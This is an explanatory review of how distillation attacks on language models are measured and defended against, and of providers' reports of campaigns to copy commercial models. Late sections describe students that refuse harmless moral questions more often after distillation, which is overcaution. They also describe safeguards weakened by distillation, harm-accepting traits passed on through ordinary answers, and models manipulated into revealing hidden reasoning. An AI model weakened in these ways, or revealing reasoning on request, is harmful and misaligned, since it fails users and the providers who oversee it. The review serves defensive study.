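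An attacker can also undo the styling. Light paraphrasing did not help, but students could learn easily from the replies once Qwen2.5-14B had rewritten them in plain language. Qwen2.5-14B is larger than any of the students, though, so an attacker who has it could train it as the student instead. A defence that only stops small students is mainly useful against attackers who want a model that is cheap to run or who cannot afford to train a larger one.

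### What a small student cannot learn

Small students can also do badly when the teacher is undefended. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One teacher wrote short solutions, and another wrote long ones with reflection and second thoughts. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks for the Qwen2.5 students.

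| Student | Short solutions | Long solutions | Long ÷ short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 0.76 |
| 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 0.79 |
| 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 0.93 |
| 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 1.04 |
| 14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | 1.09 |
| 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 1.23 |

The long solutions were ordinary output from a good reasoning model. If they had come from a defence, the last column would be its distillation effectiveness (DE), and a tester would conclude that the defence works best on small students. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's steered replies were also longer than the originals, averaging 314 tokens against 247, and contained deliberate detours, so part of any extra loss in a small student could come from length and complexity.

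To control for length, the tester could train the small student on undefended solutions as long as the defended ones, and count only the additional loss as the effect of the defence.

The effect of the teacher's strength also depends on the student's size. The 0.5B student scored 20.4 after training on a 3B teacher's solutions, but only 16.9 after training on a 72B teacher's. The 32B student did better with the larger teacher, scoring 59.5 rather than 53.0. With the 72B teacher and no defence, the distillation ratio would therefore be 3.5 times as high for the largest student as for the smallest.

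Specialisation matters as well as size. A 1.5B student specialised in mathematics coped much better with long solutions than a general model of the same size. An attacker can also adapt the training data. When Li and colleagues gave the 3B student one long solution for every four short ones, it scored 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. Such mixing may not always work, though. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites a finding that even a little long data can sharply degrade small students.

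Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured these limits more systematically. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters from scratch, using the teacher's full probabilities. They then fitted a formula for the student's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts new text:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

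L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's size, and D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would have reached if it had trained directly on ordinary text. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments.

The long second term is the part of the teacher's behaviour that the student fails to imitate. It shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more data, but grows as the teacher gets better. In an invented example, a better teacher lowers the first term, the teacher's own loss, from 2.4 to 2.2 but raises the second from 0.10 to 0.35. The student's loss, which is the sum of the two, rises from 2.50 to 2.55, so the better teacher produces the worse student. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap.

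The teacher's size doesn't appear in the formula. Two teachers with the same loss produced equally good students, whatever their sizes. This is a good reason to compare teachers by ability rather than parameter count.

The formula predicted student losses to within about 1%, so in principle it could be used to predict how well a student of an undefended teacher should do before anyone trains it. A tester would still need to run an attack to see what the defence changes. The formula also covers only loss on general text for students trained from random weights, whereas most attackers start with a capable model, see only the teacher's text and care about particular skills.

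For that more realistic attacker, the first thing to check is whether distillation improves the student at all. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated Li and colleagues' experiments and added the undistilled students' scores. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse. The differences between students trained on short and long solutions largely reflected how much each kind of solution had harmed them.

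They then looked for tasks where distillation should help, using a check that needs no training. They gave the teachers and undistilled students a few solved examples in the prompt and compared their accuracy. Of the 23 tasks in the BBH benchmark, 15 had an accuracy gap of more than 30 points. Distillation consistently helped on 11 of these when the teachers differed in size, and on 10 when they differed in the length of their reasoning. It did not reliably help on any of three tasks with gaps of 20 to 30 points. None of the mathematics benchmarks reached the 30-point threshold.

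On the tasks where distillation worked, a much stronger teacher usually produced an equally good or better student, partly because the stronger teacher solved more of the training problems and so supplied more correct examples.

The 30-point threshold is a rule of thumb based mostly on single runs, with only about 100 test questions per task. Even so, the check takes very little effort, and it could warn a tester before an experiment like *DistillGuard*'s mathematics test, where the undefended student gained nothing. It predicts whether there is something to protect, but not how well a defence protects it.

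### Distillation difficulty

For partly secured models, Huang and colleagues propose a way to predict the protection itself without an attack. Their estimate, distillation difficulty, is the loss of the attacker's patched copy before any training:

$$DD(I) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,L(\theta_0(I))\,]$$

θ₀(I) is the weights of a copy in which random layers replace the hidden set I, and the expectation averages over those random weights. A high value means the copy predicts text very badly, which should make it hard to repair.

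The derivation has three steps. The aim is to find a set whose ratio is close to that of the fully secured model. Every set has the same teacher in the denominator, so only the student's score matters. A higher test loss usually goes with a lower score, so the second step replaces the condition on scores with one on the trained students' losses:

$$L(\theta_{\text{dist}}(I)) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,L(\theta_{\text{dist}}([L]))$$

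This still requires training. The third step therefore expands the trained student's loss around its starting point:

$$L(\theta_{\text{dist}}(I)) = L(\theta_0(I)) + O\big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_{\text{dist}}(I)-\theta_0(I)\rVert\big)$$

Huang and colleagues argue that the weights of a large network move very little in training, so they drop the last term and keep the loss before training.

That last step is weak. If the dropped term were negligible, training would leave the student's loss unchanged and no attack could succeed. Fine-tuning works because tiny changes to billions of weights can add up to a large change in what a model writes. So distillation difficulty has to be judged by how well it predicts real attacks.

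To use it, the vendor hides the first layer, then the first two, and so on, and stops at the first set that satisfies

$$DD(I) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,DD([L])$$

with ε = 0.05. Huang and colleagues estimate each value from 1,500 texts, half from MMLU and half from Alpaca, and average over three sets of random weights.

Estimating distillation difficulty takes far less compute than running an attack. One attack on a 7B model makes five passes over 51,000 examples. Busbridge and colleagues count training on a token as about three times the compute of running the model on it, so one attack is equivalent to running the model on about 765,000 examples. One estimate of distillation difficulty takes 4,500 runs (1,500 texts for each of the three sets of weights). If the texts and training examples are of similar length, the attack takes about 170 times as much compute. A full search of a 32-layer model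 could require up to 32 such attacks, each with several seeds.

### How well it predicts an attack

To test the measure, Huang and colleagues hid one layer at a time, ran the attack that trains every layer of the copy, and compared the results with the distillation difficulty. The table shows results for some of the layers.

| Hidden layer | Llama2-7B: difficulty | Llama2-7B: ratio | Mistral-7B: difficulty | Mistral-7B: ratio |
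|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11.11 | 31% | 11.50 | 26% |
| 9th | 10.83 | 30% | 10.77 | 27% |
| 17th | 10.42 | 37% | 11.34 | 29% |
| 21st | 8.86 | 51% | 10.45 | 30% |
| 25th | 6.14 | 69% | 10.23 | 42% |
| 27th | 4.72 | 75% | 10.34 | 50% |
| 31st | 3.06 | 86% | 8.53 | 64% |
| All | 11.19 | 31% | 11.20 | 26% |

The Pearson correlation between difficulty and the average ratio is −0.98 for Llama2-7B, −0.92 for Mistral-7B, −0.95 for Phi-2 and −0.94 for Phi-1.5. At −1, the points would lie on a falling straight line. Within individual groups of abilities, the correlations range from −0.80 to −0.97. Rank correlations, which use only the order of the values, are weaker, at −0.80 to −0.87 for the average ratio.

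These strong correlations come mostly from the contrast between early and late layers. Among the eight positions tested in the first half of Llama2-7B, the correlation is about +0.4. This has the wrong sign, but it means little because there were only eight student models and all of them performed close to chance. Distillation difficulty can be used to tell a good position from a bad one, but not to rank the good ones.

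One reason is that copies with an early layer missing start out predicting text about as badly as uniform guessing, so their losses are of little use for judging which would be easiest to repair. Llama2-7B chooses among 32,000 tokens, and a model that gave each the same probability would have a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4. The losses of these copies are near or above that value.

With Mistral-7B's twenty-seventh layer hidden, the distillation difficulty is 92% of the value for the whole model, but the student recovered half of the teacher's average score. A 5% tolerance on the loss is therefore not the same as a 5% tolerance on the ratio. The search starts from the first layer and stops early, so it wouldn't have chosen this layer, but a vendor who compared arbitrary layers by distillation difficulty could be badly misled.

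The published values also don't always support the sets that Huang and colleagues chose:

| Teacher | Layers chosen | Difficulty | Needed for ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | first | 11.11 | 10.63 |
| Mistral-7B | first | 11.50 | 10.64 |
| Phi-2 | first two | 10.07 | 10.75 |
| Phi-1.5 | first two | 10.08 | 8.86 or 10.70 |

Phi-2 misses the threshold, as do all the larger sets of layers in the appendix, which go up to half the model, so the stated rule would have kept adding layers. For Phi-1.5, the appendix gives two values for the fully secured model, 9.33 and 11.26. The search would have stopped after one layer using the lower value and after three using the higher.

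Random variation matters here too. For Mistral-7B with its first layer hidden, three tables give difficulties of 11.50, 11.29 and 11.10, a spread of 0.40, which is most of the 0.56 that the tolerance allows. The chosen layers still worked well in the attacks, so these discrepancies cast more doubt on the rule's precision than on the general advice to hide early layers.

### The failure on OPT-350M

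Huang and colleagues hid two layers of OPT-350M at a time and found a correlation of only −0.33 between difficulty and the distillation ratio. Hiding the second pair gave the highest difficulty, 9.32, but also the highest ratio, 91%. Hiding a pair near the middle protected the model best, but the ratio was still 81%.

The range of ratios is narrow partly because guessing alone already gives a high floor of 61%. The attacks recovered between 52% and 78% of the teacher's lead over the fully secured student. Hiding two layers of this model protected it poorly wherever the layers were, and left little variation for any measure to predict.

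Huang and colleagues ran this test because they suspected that the measure might fail for shallow models. Depth alone can't explain the failure on OPT-350M, because Phi-1.5 also has 24 layers and its correlation is −0.94. The two models differ in width, training data and ability, and one failure isn't enough to tell which of these matters. Finding out whether the measure works for a new model therefore requires at least a few real attacks.

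### The transition layer

In the larger models, the results change at a certain depth, which Huang and colleagues call the transition layer. In Llama2-7B, hiding any one layer before about the fourteenth kept the student's performance close to guessing, and hiding later layers gave steadily weaker protection. In Mistral-7B, the change came at about the twenty-fourth layer. In Phi-2, hiding the first two layers gave a ratio of 29%, but hiding the next two gave 56%. In Phi-1.5, the same change raised the ratio from 35% to 56%.

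Huang and colleagues had announced a theorem about this in their workshop paper, and the later paper gives the proof. It concerns a simplified network in which each layer computes

$$\varphi_i(X) = X + A_i(X)\,X$$

X has one row of numbers for each token in the text. A_i(X) holds the attention weights, which determine how much each token takes from the others. Each row of A_i(X) adds up to 1.

The theorem assumes that the weight matrices behind the attention have bounded size, that the set of possible inputs is countable, and that no input is all zeros. The attacker replaces one layer, a fraction α of the way up, and leaves the rest exactly as they were. The replacement's weights come from a continuous random distribution. As the number of layers goes to infinity, there is a critical fraction α* with two properties:

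- If α < α*, the copy's normalised output almost surely has rank one for every input. In the proof, this means that every token ends up with the same row of numbers, so the model can no longer tell the tokens apart.
- If α > α*, there is at least one teacher for which no replacement causes this collapse on every input.

The proof splits X into the part that all tokens share and the differences between them. It argues that each layer doubles the shared part, whereas the differences grow by a factor of at most 1 + β, where β is less than 1. Now take an input with no shared part. The random replacement layer creates a little of it, and the layers above double it again and again. If enough layers remain, it overwhelms the differences. Comparing the two rates of growth gives

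$$\alpha^{*} = \log_2\frac{2}{1+\beta}$$

With β = 0.5, α* is about 0.42, or roughly the thirteenth of 32 layers. With β = 0.9, it is 0.07, or about the second layer. The theorem doesn't determine β for a real model. A value near 0.48 would fit Llama2-7B, 0.19 would fit Mistral-7B and 0.92 would fit Phi-2, so the formula can fit almost any result.

### From infinite depth to 32 layers

The most serious problem is that the intact teacher collapses too. By the proof's own argument, an input loses its differences as the layers accumulate, even without an attack, unless its shared part is exactly zero. In the idealised network, the attacker is therefore trying to copy a teacher that already fails on typical inputs.

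Real transformers avoid this with parts that the simplified network lacks. Real transformers transform the information that attention moves between tokens, and each layer contains a second network that processes every token separately. Language models also normally let a token draw only on earlier tokens. Any of these differences could change how an error grows as it passes through the layers.

One step of the proof also fails for standard attention. The claim that every layer exactly doubles the shared part requires the columns of A_i(X) to sum to 1, as well as the rows. For two tokens with values 1 and 0, and both attention weights set to 1, the layer's outputs are about 1.73 and 0.50, which sum to 2.23 instead of 2. Repeated mixing can still pull the tokens together, so the general conclusion may still hold, but the proof would need repair.

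Infinite depth also makes the attacker's task look harder than it is. The theorem treats the trained replacement as a random draw, which will almost surely differ from the original, and infinitely many layers magnify even the smallest difference without limit. In the same idealised network with 32 layers and β = 0.5, an error in the first layer grows relative to the differences by a factor of (2/1.5)³¹, or about 7,500, so the attacker would need to be very accurate, but not impossibly so. With 80 layers, the factor would be about 7 billion.

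This suggests that deeper models should be easier to protect, but the experiments neither confirm nor refute it. Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2 all have 32 layers, yet their transitions occur at widely different layers, so depth doesn't determine where the transition occurs. OPT-350M doesn't follow the pattern, since protecting its middle layers worked better than protecting its first layers. Huang and colleagues compared only the two ends of Llama2-70B, the deepest model, so the position of any transition between them is unknown.

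## What does a ratio of benchmark scores leave out?

Nearly every score so far counts correct answers. Two students with the same count can get different questions right and can also differ in ways that no benchmark measures.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

The distillation ratio uses only accuracy, which is how often the copy is right. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates accuracy from two other goals an attacker can have. Fidelity is how often the copy gives the same answer as the teacher, right or wrong. Functional equivalence means that the two models give the same output for every possible input, including inputs nobody would normally send.

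In an invented example, a teacher answers 400 of 500 four-option questions correctly. Two students each answer 320 correctly, so both have a distillation ratio of 80%. The "echoing" student repeats all of the teacher's errors and adds some of its own. The "independent" student's successes are unrelated to the teacher's.

| | Echoing student | Independent student |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 320 | 256 |
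| Only the student right | 0 | 64 |
| Only the teacher right | 80 | 144 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 100 | 12 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 0 | 24 |
| Fidelity | 84% | 54% |

The echoing student is more useful to someone preparing attacks on the teacher, though a competitor who wants to sell correct answers has no reason to prefer it. An attacker can search a faithful copy for inputs that make it fail, without the owner seeing the attempts, and then send those inputs to the teacher. The teacher also fails on 100 of the 180 questions that the echoing student gets wrong (56%), but on only 36 of the 180 that the independent student gets wrong (20%), which is no better than picking questions at random.

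High fidelity on a benchmark may not extend to the unusual inputs such an attacker needs. Jagielski and colleagues copied a clothing classifier that was about 90% accurate. The copies reached a fidelity of 93.4% on ordinary test images, but only 67.1% on images altered to mislead the original and 60.2% on random noise. Reusing the original's random seeds raised these figures only to 93.7%, 73.6% and 65.7%, because graphics processors add small random differences.

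Functional equivalence is harder still. Jagielski and colleagues describe small networks that output zero except in one tiny region, which an attacker can find only by trying inputs. If the region depends on ten pixels with 256 possible values each, that could take about 10²⁴ queries. But they extracted ordinary networks with one hidden layer almost exactly, by moving the input along a straight line and looking for kinks in the output. Each kink occurs where one neuron switches on or off, and the attacker can work out that neuron's weights from the change in slope. The attack needs raw outputs precise to about sixteen digits.

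### Do better students agree more with their teachers?

Shared errors are evidence of copying only if the student would not have made them anyway. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) controls for this, using classifiers that sort the debris of particle collisions. In all 30 teacher–student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. The distilled student also made fewer mistakes overall.

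The training method affects which errors pass from teacher to student. In *ErrOPD* (2026), a teacher sometimes wrote a made-up product code in place of a real one. Students became far more likely to abandon the real code when they were penalised for missing anything the teacher might write, but not when they were penalised for writing what the teacher was unlikely to write.

*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports that language models that agree more with their teacher do not perform better. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, the rank correlation between agreement and performance was −0.63. On GSM8K it was −0.33, which is not statistically significant, and the similarity of the reasoning text had a correlation of 0.01 with performance.

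"Performance" here probably means the student's gain from distillation, because the same analysis finds a correlation of −0.66 between performance and student size on mathematics, even though the larger students scored higher. If so, the students that gained most were not the ones that agreed most with their teachers, but this is weak evidence about final scores. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong positive correlation between gains and fidelity when it varied the amount of training data, though fidelity never reached 100%.

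### Telling the student from the teacher

Two good replies to an open-ended prompt are rarely identical, so exact agreement is a poor measure there. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, asks whether an observer can tell the two models apart. A coin toss decides which model answers. The observer sends up to q prompts, works within a computing limit t, and guesses which model it was. The observer's advantage is

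$$\text{Adv} = \left|\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

A student is indistinguishable from its teacher to within ε if no observer of a stated kind can tell the two apart with an advantage above ε on a stated set of prompts.

Hasan wrote 5,000 prompts from templates in ten categories, including reasoning, programming, formatting and safety, and kept 1,000 for testing. The teachers were 3-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 families, and the students were models from the same families with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters.

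The similarity score compares numerical summaries of the two replies' meaning and has a maximum of 1. Two small classifiers, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, learned to label single replies as the teacher's or the student's. A language model also compared pairs of replies from the Qwen models. It judged each pair in both orders, and Hasan counted only the pairs for which it chose the same reply both times.

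| Measure | Qwen, undistilled | Qwen, distilled | Llama, undistilled | Llama, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.788 | 0.862 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| DistilBERT accuracy | 77.8% | 59.8% | 64.9% | 54.5% |
| RoBERTa accuracy | 58.4% | 55.3% | 65.7% | 49.9% |
| Judge accuracy | 65.8% | 58.1% | – | – |

Distillation made the students harder to identify by every measure. RoBERTa could not distinguish the distilled Llama student from its teacher, though DistilBERT could still do so slightly. As with attacks, the performance of the best observer tested is only a lower bound on how well an observer could do.

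The judge's figures leave out the pairs it judged inconsistently, which made up 36% of pairs before distillation and 47% after. Counting those pairs as random guesses lowers the advantage from 0.158 to 0.102 for the undistilled student and from 0.081 to 0.043 for the distilled one. But even a small advantage adds up over many replies. If the judge's errors were independent, a majority vote over 100 consistently judged pairs would identify the teacher about 95% of the time.

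Hasan reports no benchmark scores for these students, so it is unknown whether the measures agree with task scores. They could easily disagree, because a student that solved every problem but laid out its answers differently from the teacher would get full marks on a benchmark and still be easy to tell from the teacher. Formatting prompts were among those where the judge could still best identify the distilled student.

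### Style, ability and untested skills

The opposite case, a student that sounds like its teacher but has much less knowledge, was common among early imitations of ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on public ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student also used a list 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. A second reply from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time.

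The students' factual knowledge got worse. These are the scores on Natural Questions for the students with 7 billion parameters:

| Training | Score | Ratio to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 55% |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 32% |
| About 6,000 similar questions, answered by ChatGPT | 22 | 71% |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 | – |

A tester who used only Natural Questions would have found that the last student reached 71% of ChatGPT's score, but would have learned nothing about the student's programming ability. The ratio also misses any ability the student acquires that no benchmark in the set covers, which works in the attacker's favour.

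Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitators would need far more data or better starting models. Attackers can now start from much stronger models and train on the worked solutions in reasoning traces. *TraceForge* (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used its reasoning data to train smaller models. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is the teacher in several of the experiments above and solves about 90% of GSM8K problems.

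*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) tested whether students trained on traces keep using the teacher's methods on new problems. The students produced steps characteristic of the teacher, and these steps tended to accompany correct answers. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the students learned more than a style. The 2023 result is therefore out of date as a limit on what attackers can copy, although a copy can still fool people who judge it by its style.

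### Do safeguards carry over?

The students in the 2023 experiments became less toxic as they trained on ChatGPT's replies, because they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT did. More recent experiments show that distillation can also weaken safeguards the student already had.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 3-billion-parameter one using only harmless instructions. The student's usefulness score, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 19.8 to 29.0. A capability ratio would have captured that improvement but missed the increase in the student's compliance with harmful requests, which rose from 12.2% to 39.8% on HarmBench, a safety test.

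Some of this damage comes from fine-tuning in general. Training the same student on the dataset's own answers, without a teacher, gave the same usefulness and a compliance rate of 22.5%. On another safety test, SORRY-Bench, training a Gemma student without a teacher did slightly more damage than distillation. A no-teacher baseline is therefore as necessary for safety scores as for capability scores.

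Budathoki and colleagues' Llama results on HarmBench suggest that the damage depends on whether the teacher and student use the same format. Compliance was 39.8% when both used chat and 29.8% when both used plain text, but it stayed near its original level, at 11.4% and 13.4%, when their formats differed. The paper attributes the damage mainly to the chat format in which the student receives its training examples, which fits these results less well.

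Even training a student on a teacher's refusals can make the student less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used OpenAI's o1-mini as a teacher. Attempts to get around o1-mini's safeguards succeeded 3.1% of the time, and the paper argues that distillation turned such minor flaws into notable failures in the student.

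A single safety score can also mislead. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distillation from a reasoning model cut the rate of private information leaks from 96.5% to 49.7% in one test, but it raised the rate of refusals of harmless moral questions from 0.5% to 32%.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Students can also acquire preferences that their training data never mentions, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which researchers told a teacher that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and trained a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose cats more often than it had before this training.

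The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights (LoRA), and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student named wolves in 9% of its replies before training. After training, it named them in 50% of replies when the test used the same instructions as training, and in 13% when the test left them out. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) gives another condition from the original work, that the teacher and student share a base model. An attacker who copies a rival's private model usually can't meet that condition.

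When the effect does occur, it is difficult to filter out. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) found that removing a visible statistical difference between the number sequences of teachers with different traits did not detectably reduce transfer. Testing only for the teacher's exact trait may also miss part of the transfer, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up related traits.

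*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) shows that a similar effect can cross model families through answers to ordinary academic questions. Tang and Yen trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal, and another to avoid such harm. Both copies then answered the same science and mathematics questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. They trained separate students on each set and tested them on workplace scenarios in which an objective conflicted with human welfare.

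| Qwen2.5-7B student of | Held-out academic questions | Avoids harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-avoiding teacher | 56.0% | 58.7% |
| Harm-accepting teacher | 57.9% | 31.0% |

Both teachers scored about 74% on the full academic test, so the distillation ratios are roughly 75% and 78%. The student with the slightly higher ratio was much more prone to causing harm.

The other teacher would have written only about 2% of the tokens in the answers differently. Excluding these tokens from training cut the gap in harm avoidance from 27.7 to 19.6 points for this student, and from 23.5 to 9.5 points for a student from IBM's Granite family. A gap remained when another model rewrote the answers, and students of the harm-accepting teacher were still less cautious than those of the original model after later safety training.

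Students of a Mistral teacher showed weaker effects, and one showed almost none. Tang and Yen deliberately gave their teachers strong opposing tendencies, so students of ordinary commercial models may differ much less. They also trained their students through add-ons, so it is unclear whether training all the weights would remove the effect.

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, propose a ratio for the transfer of behaviour from teacher to student. It reached 0.61 for Qwen2.5 and 0.32 for Llama-2 after the models were trained on harmless data from teachers with altered behaviour. This ratio and the distillation ratio measure different kinds of transfer, so they can't be averaged into one score.

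### The cost of reaching the same score

Attacks that use very different amounts of resources can also produce equal ratios. Jagielski and colleagues copied two image classifiers, one for house numbers (SVHN) and one for everyday objects (CIFAR-10). The ordinary attack trained only on images labelled by the teacher. A second attack, MixMatch, also used unlabelled images and estimated their labels itself. The table gives the copies' accuracy divided by the teacher's.

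| Teacher | Ordinary attack, 250 queries | Ordinary attack, 4,000 queries | MixMatch, 250 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56% | 90% | 92% |

MixMatch did slightly better than the ordinary attack with a sixteenth of the queries. Counting the queries needed to reach a fixed ratio captures this difference, and the count can also be used to judge defences. To reach a 90% ratio on CIFAR-10, the ordinary attack needed between 1,000 and 4,000 queries, while MixMatch needed at most 250. If no run reaches the target ratio, the tester can report only that the number needed is larger than the biggest budget tried.

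Query counts leave out the other resources an attack needs, such as data. MixMatch needed few queries partly because the attacker already had all of the teacher's training images, without the labels. An attacker with fewer images might need more queries.

Another measure is the share of computing that the teacher saves the attacker. If reaching a score s takes C₀(s) without the teacher and C₁(s) with it, the saving is

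$$1 - \frac{C_1(s)}{C_0(s)}$$

Suppose a student model needs 1,000 processor-hours to score 70% without the teacher, 200 with the undefended teacher and 600 with the defended one. The defence halves the computing time saved by using the teacher, from 80% to 40%. But the attacker trains the student until it scores 70% in either case, so the distillation ratio is the same and doesn't show the defence's effect.

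Estimating C₀ is difficult. Training a strong model without the teacher may cost too much to try, and C₀ depends on the attacker's skill and on which open models are available. The results would need updating as better open models appear.

### Why keep the simple ratio?

The ratio is still a sensible measure of ability, which is what a competitor most wants. It needs only two total scores, which papers usually publish, whereas fidelity requires every individual answer. Unlike indistinguishability, it doesn't depend on the choice of observer. It also doesn't require a guess about what training without the teacher would have cost.

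A low ratio can even set a limit on fidelity. If one model is right and the other wrong, their answers must differ. With A for the student's score, B for the teacher's and F for fidelity on the same questions,

$$A + B - 1 \;\le\; F \;\le\; 1 - |B - A|$$

The two students in the invented example could have had any fidelity from 44% to 84%. If the teacher scores 80% and the ratio is 25%, the student scores 20% and its fidelity can't exceed 40%, so it isn't a faithful copy on those questions. This limit is weak if the teacher scores poorly. If the teacher scores 25%, a student that gets nothing right could still agree with it on three quarters of the questions.

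A ratio of benchmark scores does not measure whether a student has picked up the teacher's traits. A student trained only on number sequences can take on the teacher's preferences without getting any better at the benchmark, so an owner or regulator concerned about behaviour has to test it separately.

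## What do these scores say about commercial frontier models?

Most public evidence about the copying of commercial models consists of counts of accounts and requests, which show how hard some developers worked to collect a teacher's outputs. Calculating a distillation ratio would also require test scores for the student and the teacher.

### What the providers have reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes much larger campaigns. The last column divides each total by the length of the period.

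| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek sent requests more than three times as fast, so their ranking by total depends partly on how long Anthropic counted requests. Alibaba's total is about 3,000 times the 51,000 examples in Huang and colleagues' basic attack set, so a low distillation ratio in an experiment as small as theirs is weak evidence that a commercial service could withstand a campaign like Alibaba's.

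However, an exchange is not the same as a training example. Anthropic says Zhipu made over 3 million exchanges during ten days in June, most of them to clean up outputs Zhipu had already collected. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and Alibaba also used it to help develop training software. Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies to them as coming from its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

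The counts also leave out some of the data. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax secretly ran a service that resold access to US models. The September report gives no total for either. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers purchased conversations harder to stop than direct attacks.

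OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes an operation that began in early July and aimed to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking the encryption. OpenAI has banned up to tens of thousands of accounts in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google counted over 100,000 requests to Gemini in a single campaign, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

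Neither of Anthropic's reports gives a student's scores before and after distillation, so nobody can calculate a ratio from them. The September report says the company's own research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, and that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. Both findings would matter a great deal for judging the threat, but outsiders can't tell how large the effects were without scores. The Frontier Model Forum brief describes methods and targets but gives no counts or scores.

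### Attribution and replies

Anthropic's February report bases its attributions on internet addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. This evidence can identify who sent the requests but can't show how much a model improved as a result.

OpenAI also linked people associated with Moonshot to parts of the July campaign. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI did not offer hard evidence for this.

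DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used compression technique and said the accusations were meant to hold back Chinese AI. Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime among the companies it accused.

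Tian is right that distillation is common and often legitimate, but that doesn't answer the specific claims about fraudulent accounts and hidden reasoning. Martindale reports that the Chinese government warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

### What commercial services withhold

Providers typically withhold the full reasoning trace as well as token probabilities. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, and Anthropic encrypts the original. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts also can't edit the instructions or messages that come before that reasoning in a conversation, because attackers often used such edits to expose the reasoning.

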